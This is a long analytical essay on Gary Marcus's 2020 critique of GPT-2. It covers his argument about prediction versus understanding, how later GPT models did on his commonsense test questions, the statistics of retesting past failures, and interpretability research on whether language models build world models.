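# Gary Marcus's "GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence" (2020) and how its claims held up

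## What the essay argued

In January 2020, The Gradient, an online magazine about artificial intelligence, published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The essay is about GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of English in fluent prose, which the company OpenAI had announced in February 2019. Marcus claimed that GPT-2 understood nothing of what it wrote. He took this as evidence against the theory that a system with very little built into it can become intelligent by learning from enough data, and he concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

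People still argue over the essay because later events seem to support both sides. Scott Alexander's *My Bet* (2022) used it as the leading example of a cycle in which somebody ("usually Gary Marcus") shows a new AI failing at trivial tasks, and a bigger program of the same sort then succeeds at them. Marcus's *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) still argued that scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power to the same basic design, had failed to produce general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had dismissed Marcus's complaint in 2019, said in an April 2026 lecture that large language models are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

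### A program that predicts the next word

Marcus is a psychologist who had long criticised neural networks before he wrote about GPT-2. Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. By his own account, he has argued against standard neural networks since his first publication, in 1992. He is a professor emeritus at New York University and founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016.

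GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI trained it on forty gigabytes of articles that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, according to Seabrook's New Yorker article *The Next Word* (2019). VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* put the total at about 10 billion words.

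Training works like this. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next, then nudges the parameters so that this word would have been a little more likely. It does this over and over across the whole collection. In symbols, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make

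$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

as large as possible, where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. No term in that sum stands for grammar, or truth, or where anybody left their keys. If the model picks up any of these, it does so because they help with the guessing.

A user types a prompt, and the network computes probabilities for the next word. The software picks one word, adds it to the end, and runs the longer text through the network again. The text added this way is called the completion. If a prompt describes someone who grew up in Athens and stops just before naming the language they speak fluently, the software will probably pick "Greek". The software usually chooses partly at random, which researchers call sampling, so the same prompt can produce a sensible completion on one try and a silly one on the next. Anyone judging GPT-2 by single completions has to account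 for this variation, and Marcus noted that the answers varied wildly from trial to trial.

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, saying it wrote too well to be safe. Some critics thought this was a publicity stunt. By the end of 2019, The Economist had "interviewed" GPT-2. Marcus pointed out that for every answer the magazine printed, it had discarded four that were less coherent or less funny.

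### Two theories under test

Marcus argued that GPT-2 should interest psychologists because it came close to being an experiment on an old question, how much of the mind is inborn.

Nativism is the view that intelligence depends on inborn structures. Marcus, who counts himself a nativist, traces it back to Plato and to Kant, who thought space, time and causality were inborn. He names two more recent nativists, the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that children are born with a universal grammar, and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues for inborn ways of representing physical objects. Empiricism, which Marcus associates with the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, is the view that intelligence can come from experience, with hardly anything inborn.

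GPT-2 sits far towards Locke's end. OpenAI gave it no grammar, no categories of noun and verb, and no prior notion of objects, places or causes. Marcus conceded that nobody can build a literal blank slate, since a network needs some architecture and some learning procedure, and he called pure empiricism a straw man. But GPT-2, he wrote, "comes awfully close." One can object that Locke was talking about sensory experience, and GPT-2 had only text. Marcus dismissed this in a footnote: people understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without any pictures. (They do, though they have usually seen a baby.)

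The other idea Marcus tested came from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. In a 2015 interview with The Guardian, Hinton described work at Google on "thought vectors", lists of numbers that researchers hoped could encode thoughts. As an example, he said that if you take the vector for Paris, subtract the one for France and add the one for Italy, you get Rome. He expected this approach to lead to common sense and something close to human reasoning. Chomsky's tradition instead represents a sentence as a tree. In "the dog chased the cat", "the cat" is a phrase that joins with "chased" to form a larger phrase, which in turn joins with "the dog". GPT-2 uses vectors throughout and has no built-in trees.

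Marcus also wrote that if a system without syntactic trees really could converse and reason, its success would be "a powerful indictment of linguistics" and would vindicate Hinton.

### From failed completions to advice

Marcus gave GPT-2 generous credit, listing six strengths. Its sentences were almost always grammatical, and in small batches they were often indistinguishable from a native speaker's. It stayed roughly on topic and kept track of the characters in a passage. It sometimes got commonplace facts right, such as the name for the moon blocking the sun. It handled typos and missing words. Its engineers had achieved this with almost no hand-written rules, which Marcus found formidable.

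Then came what he called the "dealbreaker". Given a few lines about everyday events, GPT-2 could not reliably say what had happened or what would happen next. Asked in effect to add one trophy to two, it produced five. From there the argument runs:

1. GPT-2 began with almost no built-in knowledge of language or the world. (Observation.)
2. It had an enormous amount of text and computing power. (Observation.)
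3. It still failed at keeping track of simple events. (Observation.)
4. So learning to predict words had not produced understanding, and the blank-slate theory had so far failed its test. (Inference.)
5. So it was time to consider investing in different approaches. (Advice.)

The observations are mostly sound. Marcus ran the prompts himself on public websites, published the outputs, and admitted that GPT-2 sometimes got such questions right. But his summary of the failures, "the system has no idea what it is talking about", is a diagnosis of their cause, whereas the observation is only that many completions were wrong.

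The argument depends mostly on two inferences. First, Marcus inferred from GPT-2's wrong answers that it lacked understanding. He put this strongly, comparing GPT-2 to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked almost entirely by matching keywords, and writing that anything resembling genuine understanding in GPT-2 was "an illusion". Second, he treated the failure of one program as evidence against a theory, empiricism. GPT-2's failure counts heavily against empiricism only if GPT-2 was close to the best that data and computing power could do, and Marcus said as much when he wrote that empiricism had enjoyed "every advantage in the world".

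GPT-2 was a large trial by the standards of 2019, but the New Yorker article that Marcus quoted also gave reason to doubt that this was enough. In it, Seabrook reported that the computing power available for AI was growing tenfold a year, and compared GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters with the trillions of connections in a human brain. Judged by those figures, GPT-2 was an early and rather small trial. This is the weakest part of Marcus's argument, and Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022) criticized it directly.

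The essay's advice is the easiest part to accept, because Marcus only asked people to consider investing in other approaches. Someone who expected larger language models to keep improving could still agree with it if they thought the field was relying too heavily on them.

### What Marcus forecast, and what readers remember

Readers have tended to remember the essay as bolder than it was. Within the month, The Next Web's *Why the smartest AI is still dumber than a toddler* (2020) said that, in Marcus's view, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) "won't get us anywhere near human-level intelligence" without deep understanding. In 2022 Alexander summarized the essay as describing a noble test that failed, "proving that something more is necessary", and in his follow-up he wrote that Marcus treated GPT's failures as evidence that purely statistical AI is a dead end.

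"Proving" and "dead end" are Alexander's words. Marcus wrote that the experiment had failed "so far" and that empiricism "thus far" had not worked. He wrote that GPT-2 "appears to be" counter-evidence to the blank-slate view and that it "doesn't seem like great news" for thought vectors. His last sentence calls GPT-2 both a triumph for empiricism and a sign that other approaches deserve a look. He never states outright that a larger model must fail.

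Alexander's bolder reading does have some basis in the essay, because Marcus drops his hedges in one place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, had said that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding." Marcus called this "fundamentally misguided", arguing that prediction is only one component of comprehension. Sutskever was talking about a perfect predictor, so Marcus's objection applies to every future model of this type, whatever its size.

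Marcus quoted Sutskever's sentence word for word but presented it as something Sutskever told The New Yorker. Seabrook had actually heard it in a recording of a March 2019 lecture and then asked Sutskever about it in person. In his reply, which Marcus's essay omits, Sutskever said he had used "understanding" informally and meant that a system that predicts the next word "well enough" ought to understand, while one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. GPT-2's blunders fit that claim well, because it allows for degrees of understanding.

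It would be unfair to say Marcus predicted that no larger model would ever count the trophies correctly.

 

He made no such prediction, but he did imply that bigger models of the same design would remain unreliable about who did what to whom, where and why, and that reliable understanding would require a different design. If he had expected the next GPT to track events reliably, he would have had little reason to advise investors to look elsewhere.

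A few weeks later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) stated the forecast as his "strongest, most central claim": AI systems that do not reason over detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". He allowed that larger data sets and improved architectures had some value, but said the field needed a more fundamental rethink. Even this claim covers only systems without such models, and it leaves open whether a big enough network might form them by itself.

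Later models could confirm or refute the forecast about reliability. They are less able to settle the dispute with Sutskever, because a model could answer every one of Marcus's questions and he could still deny that it understood them. Steven Pinker, a fellow nativist, took roughly this position on the later GPT models in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that each scaled-up model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, but added that success would show neither that human language works like a GPT nor that general intelligence was near. He may be right about human minds, but his argument is a weaker defence of the 2020 essay, because Marcus had already agreed that a system that could converse and reason without syntactic trees would be bad news for linguistics.

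### The quarrel before January 2020

By the time the essay appeared, Marcus had been arguing publicly with deep-learning researchers for two years. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* set off a dispute in January 2018, and Han (2018), in *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, predicted that it would not be the year's last AI debate on Twitter. That November, Marcus and LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued on Twitter for about a week. The Next Web collected their tweets in *World-renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*. LeCun's position was milder than the tone suggests. He held that something was obviously missing and that deep learning would be part of the solution.

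In 2019 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, which urged the field to pay more attention to internal models of the world. On December 23 of that year, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, for two hours in Montreal. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that the two agreed on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and disagreed mainly about terminology and history.

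In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus recalls that LeCun dismissed the book and accused him of fighting a "rearguard action" when he began posting GPT-2's mistakes on Twitter in the autumn of 2019. The first examples, in October, involved numbers. According to Marcus's January 2020 essay, LeCun replied that the problem was specific to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. That was a reasonable reply to a few arithmetic errors, and it was easy to test. For the essay, Marcus wrote prompts about animals, mislaid objects, broken bottles and swallowed acid, and GPT-2 got most of those wrong too.

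## The test questions and how later models answered them

A seven-year-old could easily answer most of the questions Marcus put to GPT-2, and anyone with access to a newer model could retry them in an afternoon. Several people did, first on GPT-3 and then on GPT-4. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether the failures were specific to GPT-2 or common to the whole approach. But the results are easy to misread, because the testers mostly picked questions that an earlier model had already got wrong.

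### Nine questions and two models

The table shows nine of the essay's questions, on counting, location, cause, danger and little-known facts. Marcus had published some of them as images, and Alexander typed them out in *My Bet*. In June 2022 Alexander ran all nine, word for word, through an improved version of GPT-3. The last two columns show the model's answers and Alexander's marks.

| Prompt | GPT-2, 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 | Mark |
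|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | five | three | right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | right |
| Keys left in a pub, owner goes home | on an "old genie" in a tower in England | in my purse | wrong |
| Water bottle breaks, all the water comes out, leaving… | 6–8 drops of beer | a third of a litre of water | wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | you get sick of it fast | you die | right |
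| Dropping an anvil on your foot | it cramps up | it bleeds | doubtful |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent… | Creole | Greek | right |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent… | English | German | right |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent… | Spanish | Spanish | doubtful |

GPT-2's wrong answers were in the right category but got the detail wrong. It answered the trophy question with a number and the Mykonos question with a language. Marcus pointed out the same pattern in two more examples in his February 2020 paper. GPT-2 gave "at my mom's house" as the location of clothes that their owner had left at the dry cleaner's. For a prompt in which six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen.

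GPT-2 did no better at simple logic. In his essay in The Gradient, Marcus gave it the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, and it only repeated the first premise. When the premises were that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, its conclusion was "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight."

GPT-2 could produce some of the right answers. Marcus ran one prompt three times. It was about a man from Delphi and included the fact that Delphi is in Greece. GPT-2 answered that the man most likely spoke Greek the first time, Latin the second, and "Coptic Arabic" the third.

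The essay's only overall score comes from a pilot benchmark, on which GPT-2 got about 20.6%. Marcus (2019) had presented the benchmark the month before in *Deep Understanding*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The dry-cleaner and frog questions come from this benchmark, which was meant to test what Marcus and Davis called deep understanding, the ability to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions (who, what, where, why, when and how). The essay doesn't give the number of questions, the marking rule or a score for people, so it is hard to tell whether the result is precise enough to justify the decimal place.

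### GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model was 116 times larger than GPT-2, according to *GPT 3* by the writer Gwern. Gwern reran Marcus's examples on GPT-3 and got mostly good answers.

Another user got similar results with a prompt that described a conversation with Stephen Hawking, "a very smart man" who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 answered that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would kill you, that an anvil would crush your foot, and that A was bigger than C. It also answered that two plates with one cookie each held two cookies, but that three such plates held eight. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line itself, which told Hawking he was wrong and gave the correct answer, three.

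Gwern argued that a failed prompt does not prove the knowledge is missing, and the cookie exchange illustrates this well. GPT-3 gave the wrong answer first but could produce the right one. A prompt that reads like the start of a silly story may well get a silly continuation. This is a fair objection to inferring ignorance from a single completion, but it does less to answer Marcus's complaint about reliability, since users can't be expected to introduce the program as Stephen Hawking to get a correct count of cookies.

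Marcus and Davis ran a larger test, on GPT-3, that August. OpenAI gave them no access to the model, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, they wrote that the program "has no idea what it's talking about". The full results, in their online supplement *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), were more mixed, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests.

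They also rightly called those numbers "essentially meaningless". The 157 tests covered only about 80 distinct prompts, most of them run at two settings, one that always took the most probable continuation and one that added some randomness. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and threw away every prompt that the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of how many they threw away. So we can't infer much from the 45% success rate about how GPT-3 did on everyday questions.

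Every prompt in the set had already failed once, on the game's version of GPT-3. When Summers-Stay ran the same prompts on GPT-3 itself, nearly half passed. The two versions may have differed, so this wasn't a clean repeat, but it suggests that many of the failures were partly bad luck.

### The 2022 rerun, from both sides

Two years later Alexander gave six of the failed prompts printed in the magazine to the same improved GPT-3 that had answered the nine questions in the table, and scored it 4.5 out of six. In 2020 GPT-3 had continued a story about a teaspoon of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice with "You are now dead." In the newer version's continuation, the drinker took a sip to see whether the taste was ruined. The newer version also correctly said where the dry cleaning was. It got no marks for a story about buying Jack a top when he already has one, which it continued with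 "He will like a bottom," and half a mark for the story about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit.

The 2020 model had already answered at least two of the six questions correctly at the other setting. One asked how to get a dining table through a doorway narrower than the table. At the first setting, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half, and the magazine printed that answer. At the second, it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another question, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The printed answer ended up describing the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also marked as a success. When Alexander found these two "fixed" in 2022, the change was partly due to chance, because the questions had been tried again.

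Davis immediately noticed that retesting only the failures could reveal improvement but not decline. So in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) ran 80 prompts from the old set, including earlier successes, through the version of GPT-3 then publicly available. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%.

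That is a much smaller gain than Alexander's results suggest, and with samples this small, a five-point gap could easily be chance. GPT-3 did worse on the frog question in 2022, counting five frogs after correctly counting seven in 2020. But Davis and Marcus ran each prompt only once in 2022, so this decline may also have been chance.

The marking was strict, too. In one story a diner has cold tomato soup and no spoon. GPT-3's answer was to ask the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus failed it because of the fork. They also failed the bathing-suit answer that Alexander had given half a mark. Their version was nearly identical to his, except for a suggestion that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather.

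Davis and Marcus did find a change that doesn't show in the totals. The answers were less bizarre and varied less between runs, and the errors were subtler. In one story, Tessa meets her friend Grace, who has to give up her new dog because Katie is severely allergic to it. GPT-2 would probably have become incoherent long before the ending. GPT-3 sensibly had Tessa adopt the dog and take it home, but then added that the dog and Katie "have been best friends ever since".

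In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer correctly. He thought that newer models had fixed some of his examples but not the general problems. He also gave a new example from Davis. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt had recently raised GPT-3's scores on some problem-solving tests, so Davis added it to a question about when a cow that had died the day before would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that a new cow takes that long to be born. Davis posted more failures online in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), where he described them as somewhat cherry-picked.

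### How much could be luck

Suppose a model answers every question in some set correctly half the time, at random. Somebody tries it, writes down nine failures and publishes them. A year later somebody else runs those nine questions on the very same model. On average 4.5 of them will pass, and the model hasn't changed at all. More generally, if the old model gets question $i$ right with probability $p_i$, then rerunning it on $n$ of its own failures gives an average of

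$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

passes. A retest of old failures shows improvement only to the extent that it beats that number.

We can roughly estimate the role of luck in Alexander's two retests. If GPT-2 had a 20.6% chance of getting any one question right, which was its score on the pilot benchmark, it would pass about two of the nine questions it had failed on a second try, and five or more only about 2% of the time. The newer model passed five even on a strict count, so luck is a poor explanation. Marcus himself conceded the improvement.

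The other retest is much weaker evidence. Take the 45% success rate from August 2020 as the chance for each question. An unimproved GPT-3 would pass four or more of the six about one time in four. Marcus suggested that Alexander's result on these questions "may have been a fluke", and on these figures it may have been. (Both estimates treat the questions as equally hard and independent, which they surely weren't. A question that somebody picked because the model failed it is probably harder than average, and that makes luck a worse explanation in both cases.)

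### Trenton and the missing keys

An answer can also be marked wrong because the question was bad. In *My Bet*, Alexander defended GPT-3's answer about Trenton. He argued that Americans who grew up speaking English don't usually tell other Americans that they speak it fluently, so Spanish is a sensible guess when somebody from New Jersey mentions being fluent in a language. GPT-3's continuation also had the speaker say she was proud to be a Latina. When Alexander instead wrote that someone grew up in Trenton and asked for their most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

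I think he is right about Trenton, and mostly right about the keys.

The prompt "My keys are now" does suggest that the keys have moved. When Alexander asked GPT-3 directly where someone's keys would be if they left them on a table in a bar and went home, it answered that they would be on the table. But that was his third wording. With the second, GPT-3 had answered that the keys would be gone by the next morning, which is plausible but wasn't the answer he was looking for. A tester who rewords a question until the model gets it right is also selecting results, in this case successes.

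GPT-3's answer to the broken bottle question is also wrong in a way that ambiguity doesn't excuse. According to the prompt, all the water came out, but GPT-3's answer left a third of a litre in the bottle.

### GPT-4 and after

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's post gave it all fifteen questions Alexander had used, nine from the GPT-2 essay and six from the GPT-3 article. GPT-4 got every one right. The reader had first asked it for short answers, which probably made little difference.

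A model that got each question right half the time would score fifteen out of fifteen about once in 33,000 tries ($2^{15} = 32{,}768$), so luck is an unlikely explanation for this perfect score. But a model that got one question in ten wrong would still pass all fifteen about one time in five, so the score is compatible with quite a few mistakes on other questions. The fifteen also left out Marcus's logic questions and most of the August 2020 set.

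The more serious worry is contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers were in the training data. By 2023 Marcus's questions had been on the web for up to three years. In 2022 he had suggested that OpenAI might be adding such examples to its training sets, whose contents it kept secret. Alexander tried to rule this out for GPT-3 by pairing each question with a similar one of his own, and he found no sign of it. The reader who tested GPT-4 also saw no drop after rewording questions, but reworded only a couple. Most of the pages that carried these questions also printed the models' wrong answers, so a model that had merely memorized those pages might repeat the mistakes. Contamination probably explains little of the jump, though these tests can't rule it out.

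GPT-4 still made mistakes on questions that look even easier. For example, it could name the wrong word when asked about the third word of a sentence. Spelling and letter-counting questions are a special case because a language model receives tokens rather than separate letters, unless something spells the letters out. Errors on those questions are weak evidence about whether a model can follow a story about keys.

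By February 2025 Marcus was testing tasks closer to office work. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, for a table of every US state with its population, area and median household income. It left out some states, and it made mistakes when he asked for the number of vowels in each Canadian province's name. A subscriber then tried similar requests on o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained further to work through intermediate steps before answering. It listed all fifty states, added population densities when asked, and counted the vowels in the states' names without the errors Marcus had found.

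This was a single unscored run, and the subscriber expected some figures in the table to still be wrong. It does show that Marcus had tested a weaker model than the best one on sale. It also shows how much the complaints had changed in five years, from models failing to add one trophy to two, to models leaving rows out of a fifty-row table. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with stronger models, and old questions are of little use for measuring how often those models still make mistakes. To measure that, testers need to choose new questions before seeing any answers, run each one several times, and have people answer the same questions for comparison.

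## Prediction, understanding and innate knowledge

GPT-4 answered the old questions correctly, but Marcus had argued in The Gradient that predicting words is different from understanding them. In his view, a program that can continue a story hasn't necessarily worked out what happened in it. He called working this out "interpretation" and thought it made up most of comprehension.

### Surprise and understanding

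People predict too, as Marcus pointed out. They expect "the sky is" to end in "blue", so they process "blue" faster. But they also understand sentences they would never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience was probably a little surprised when he compared the subject of his eighteenth sonnet to a summer's day, and they understood him anyway.

The sonnet shows that somebody can understand a sentence without having predicted it. This is compatible with Sutskever's claim that a system that predicts well enough will understand, because good prediction could be enough for understanding without being necessary for it.

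In his example, Marcus also treats a prediction as a single guess that is either right or wrong. In training, a language model instead receives a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the actual next word. If the model gave "summer's" one chance in a thousand, the penalty is about 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a word it gave a one-in-two chance. It then uses "summer's" to predict the rest of the line. Even a perfect predictor, in this sense, would give low probabilities to the surprising words in good poetry, and those probabilities would be accurate.

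In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that to predict the next token well, a system has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. His best example comes from a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In the example, a detective novel breaks off on the last page, just before the detective names the murderer. To give the right name a high probability, a predictor has to have followed the plot.

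The same reasoning applies to Marcus's trophy example. He wrote, correctly, that knowing a number comes next is not the same as inferring what has happened. But a model that predicts only that a number comes next will divide its probability among two, three and five, which raises its training loss. A model that counts can put nearly all its probability on three. Training therefore rewards counting, though probably not by much, because very few words on the web depend on a count. A small network gains more from learning grammar and topic first. This is a plausible explanation of why GPT-2 wrote so well and counted so badly, and it suggests that a bigger network might learn to count.

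In his other argument, Marcus compared GPT-2 with ELIZA, a chatbot built by the MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum. Seabrook tells how Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it freely. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and merely had a larger database.

The comparison to ELIZA is still a sound warning, because feeling understood by a program is poor evidence that the program understands. It is weaker as a description of GPT-2. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's keyword rules himself, so anyone could read them and see how simply the program produced its replies. Nobody wrote GPT-2's rules, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out whether anything in its 1.5 billion parameters keeps track of a story.

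### A five-year-old's world model

In his 2022 reply to Alexander, Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The newer models had learned from more text, which helps a pattern matcher, but he saw no reason to think they had gained "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed.

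Alexander disagreed about what the failures meant. He thought that world-modelling comes in degrees and that people build it up from simpler pattern-matching. As evidence, he put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He added that adults accept absurd stories in their dreams. He gave his account about a 50% chance of being right.

The scores are weak evidence, because the child and GPT-3 were only a question and a half apart on fifteen questions. Testers had also picked those questions because a GPT model failed them, while nobody had looked for questions that trip up five-year-olds. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the exact scores. If a few silly answers prove that a system has no world model, then small children have none either, which a nativist can hardly accept. Marcus would have to show that the models' failures differ in kind from a child's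 or are much harder to fix.

Marcus wrote that language models without symbolic parts are "inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world", and that if this ever changed he could retire. He allowed that GPT-4 might take three paragraphs to break where GPT-3 took one. But he didn't say how well a model would have to do to prove him wrong, so any remaining error can count in his favour.

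Sutskever's position has the same problem, because any model's failure can be explained by saying that it doesn't yet predict well enough. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". If prediction is the measure of understanding, a good predictor cannot lack understanding.

A fair test needs evidence that could count against either side. A network trained only on text would count against Marcus if its internal states tracked the facts the text describes. A network that predicts almost perfectly without a coherent picture of what it is predicting would count against Sutskever. Researchers have found some examples of both.

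### Maps inside the network

Marcus wrote in his essay that current systems "have no real sense of time, or place, or causality". Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested the claims about time and place on Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed in the names of nearly 40,000 places and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

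The probe for the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in location among places left out of the fitting. A similar probe accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died. For places within New York City, the share was only 36%.

If Llama-2 stored only which country each place is in, the probe could still produce a decent map by learning where the countries are. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data and tested it on those countries. Its average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. They called the result weak evidence that the network itself had learned the geography.

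They also checked whether the network uses such information. When they fixed the activation of a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 as it completed a sentence about when a song, film or book was written, its predicted decade changed.

After this, it's hard to maintain that language models have no sense of place or time at all. But mapping the world's cities is a modest achievement. Earlier researchers had recovered cities' rough positions using only how often their names occur together in text, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that such word associations may explain what probes find. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves wrote that their maps are not a causal world model, and knowing where cities are doesn't show that a model can keep track of where someone left their keys.

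Stronger evidence comes from tracing how a model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that internal features for Texas were active as an intermediate step in its reasoning from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, the capital of California. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example may not be typical.

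A model can also have a representation but fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models have trouble using representations they learn from a prompt, and *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples lead models to use them.

### Good directions from a bad map

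The best evidence for Marcus comes from two studies of networks that predict superbly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, began with a theorem that at first seems to favour Sutskever. Take any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street grid. A model recovers that world if, after any sequence $s$ that leads to state $q$,

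$$L^m(s) = L^W(q),$$

which means that the continuations the model allows are exactly the ones the world allows. They proved that a model recovers the world if and only if it is always exactly right about which single next steps are legal. So perfect prediction does give you the rules.

A program may predict almost perfectly without understanding anything. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, a thousand rows and no winner, where players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is almost never full. This is a serious problem for Sutskever's softer claim that predicting "well enough" brings understanding.

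Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, which they generated from a street map and records of taxi rides. They trained one network on the shortest routes and another, with the same architecture and 1.5 billion parameters as the full-size GPT-2, on random routes.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
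| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats two routes to the same spot alike (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tells different spots apart (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

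The researchers drew the street map implied by the second network's directions, and it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers where Manhattan has none. That network still handled detours well until they became very frequent. The first network gave excellent directions but got lost after a few wrong turns. Both were equally good at picking a legal next turn, so what a network learns about its world depends heavily on its training data, in ways that its prediction score doesn't show.

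The same study tested GPT-4 on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about what could still be true, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. This result fits well with Marcus's complaint about an unreliable grasp of events.

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. Three left out distance altogether.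 A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

Kepler also predicted orbits without a law of gravity, and people still credit him with some understanding of planets. Still, the network fell well short of the deeper understanding that Sutskever expects from prediction. An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why. When researchers had networks reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often got the pieces wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board, so the networks had kept the information they needed for the next move.

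These were small networks trained only on directions, orbits or games, so the results don't carry over directly to a large model whose training data included physics textbooks. They do show that Marcus was right to distinguish predicting well from having a model of the world, at least as a difference to test for.

### Eight discs and six Olympiad problems

In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, reported that leading models were less than 80% accurate with seven discs and almost always failed with eight. He presented this as support for what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks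 generalise to cases similar to their training data but fail on less similar ones. One of Apple's lead authors told him that models failed even when the researchers gave them the solution method.

Critics answered quickly. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who listed the language model Claude as his co-author, pointed out that Apple had asked models to list every move. A tower of $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767, more than the models had room to write. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for that instead. Lawsen also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving them.

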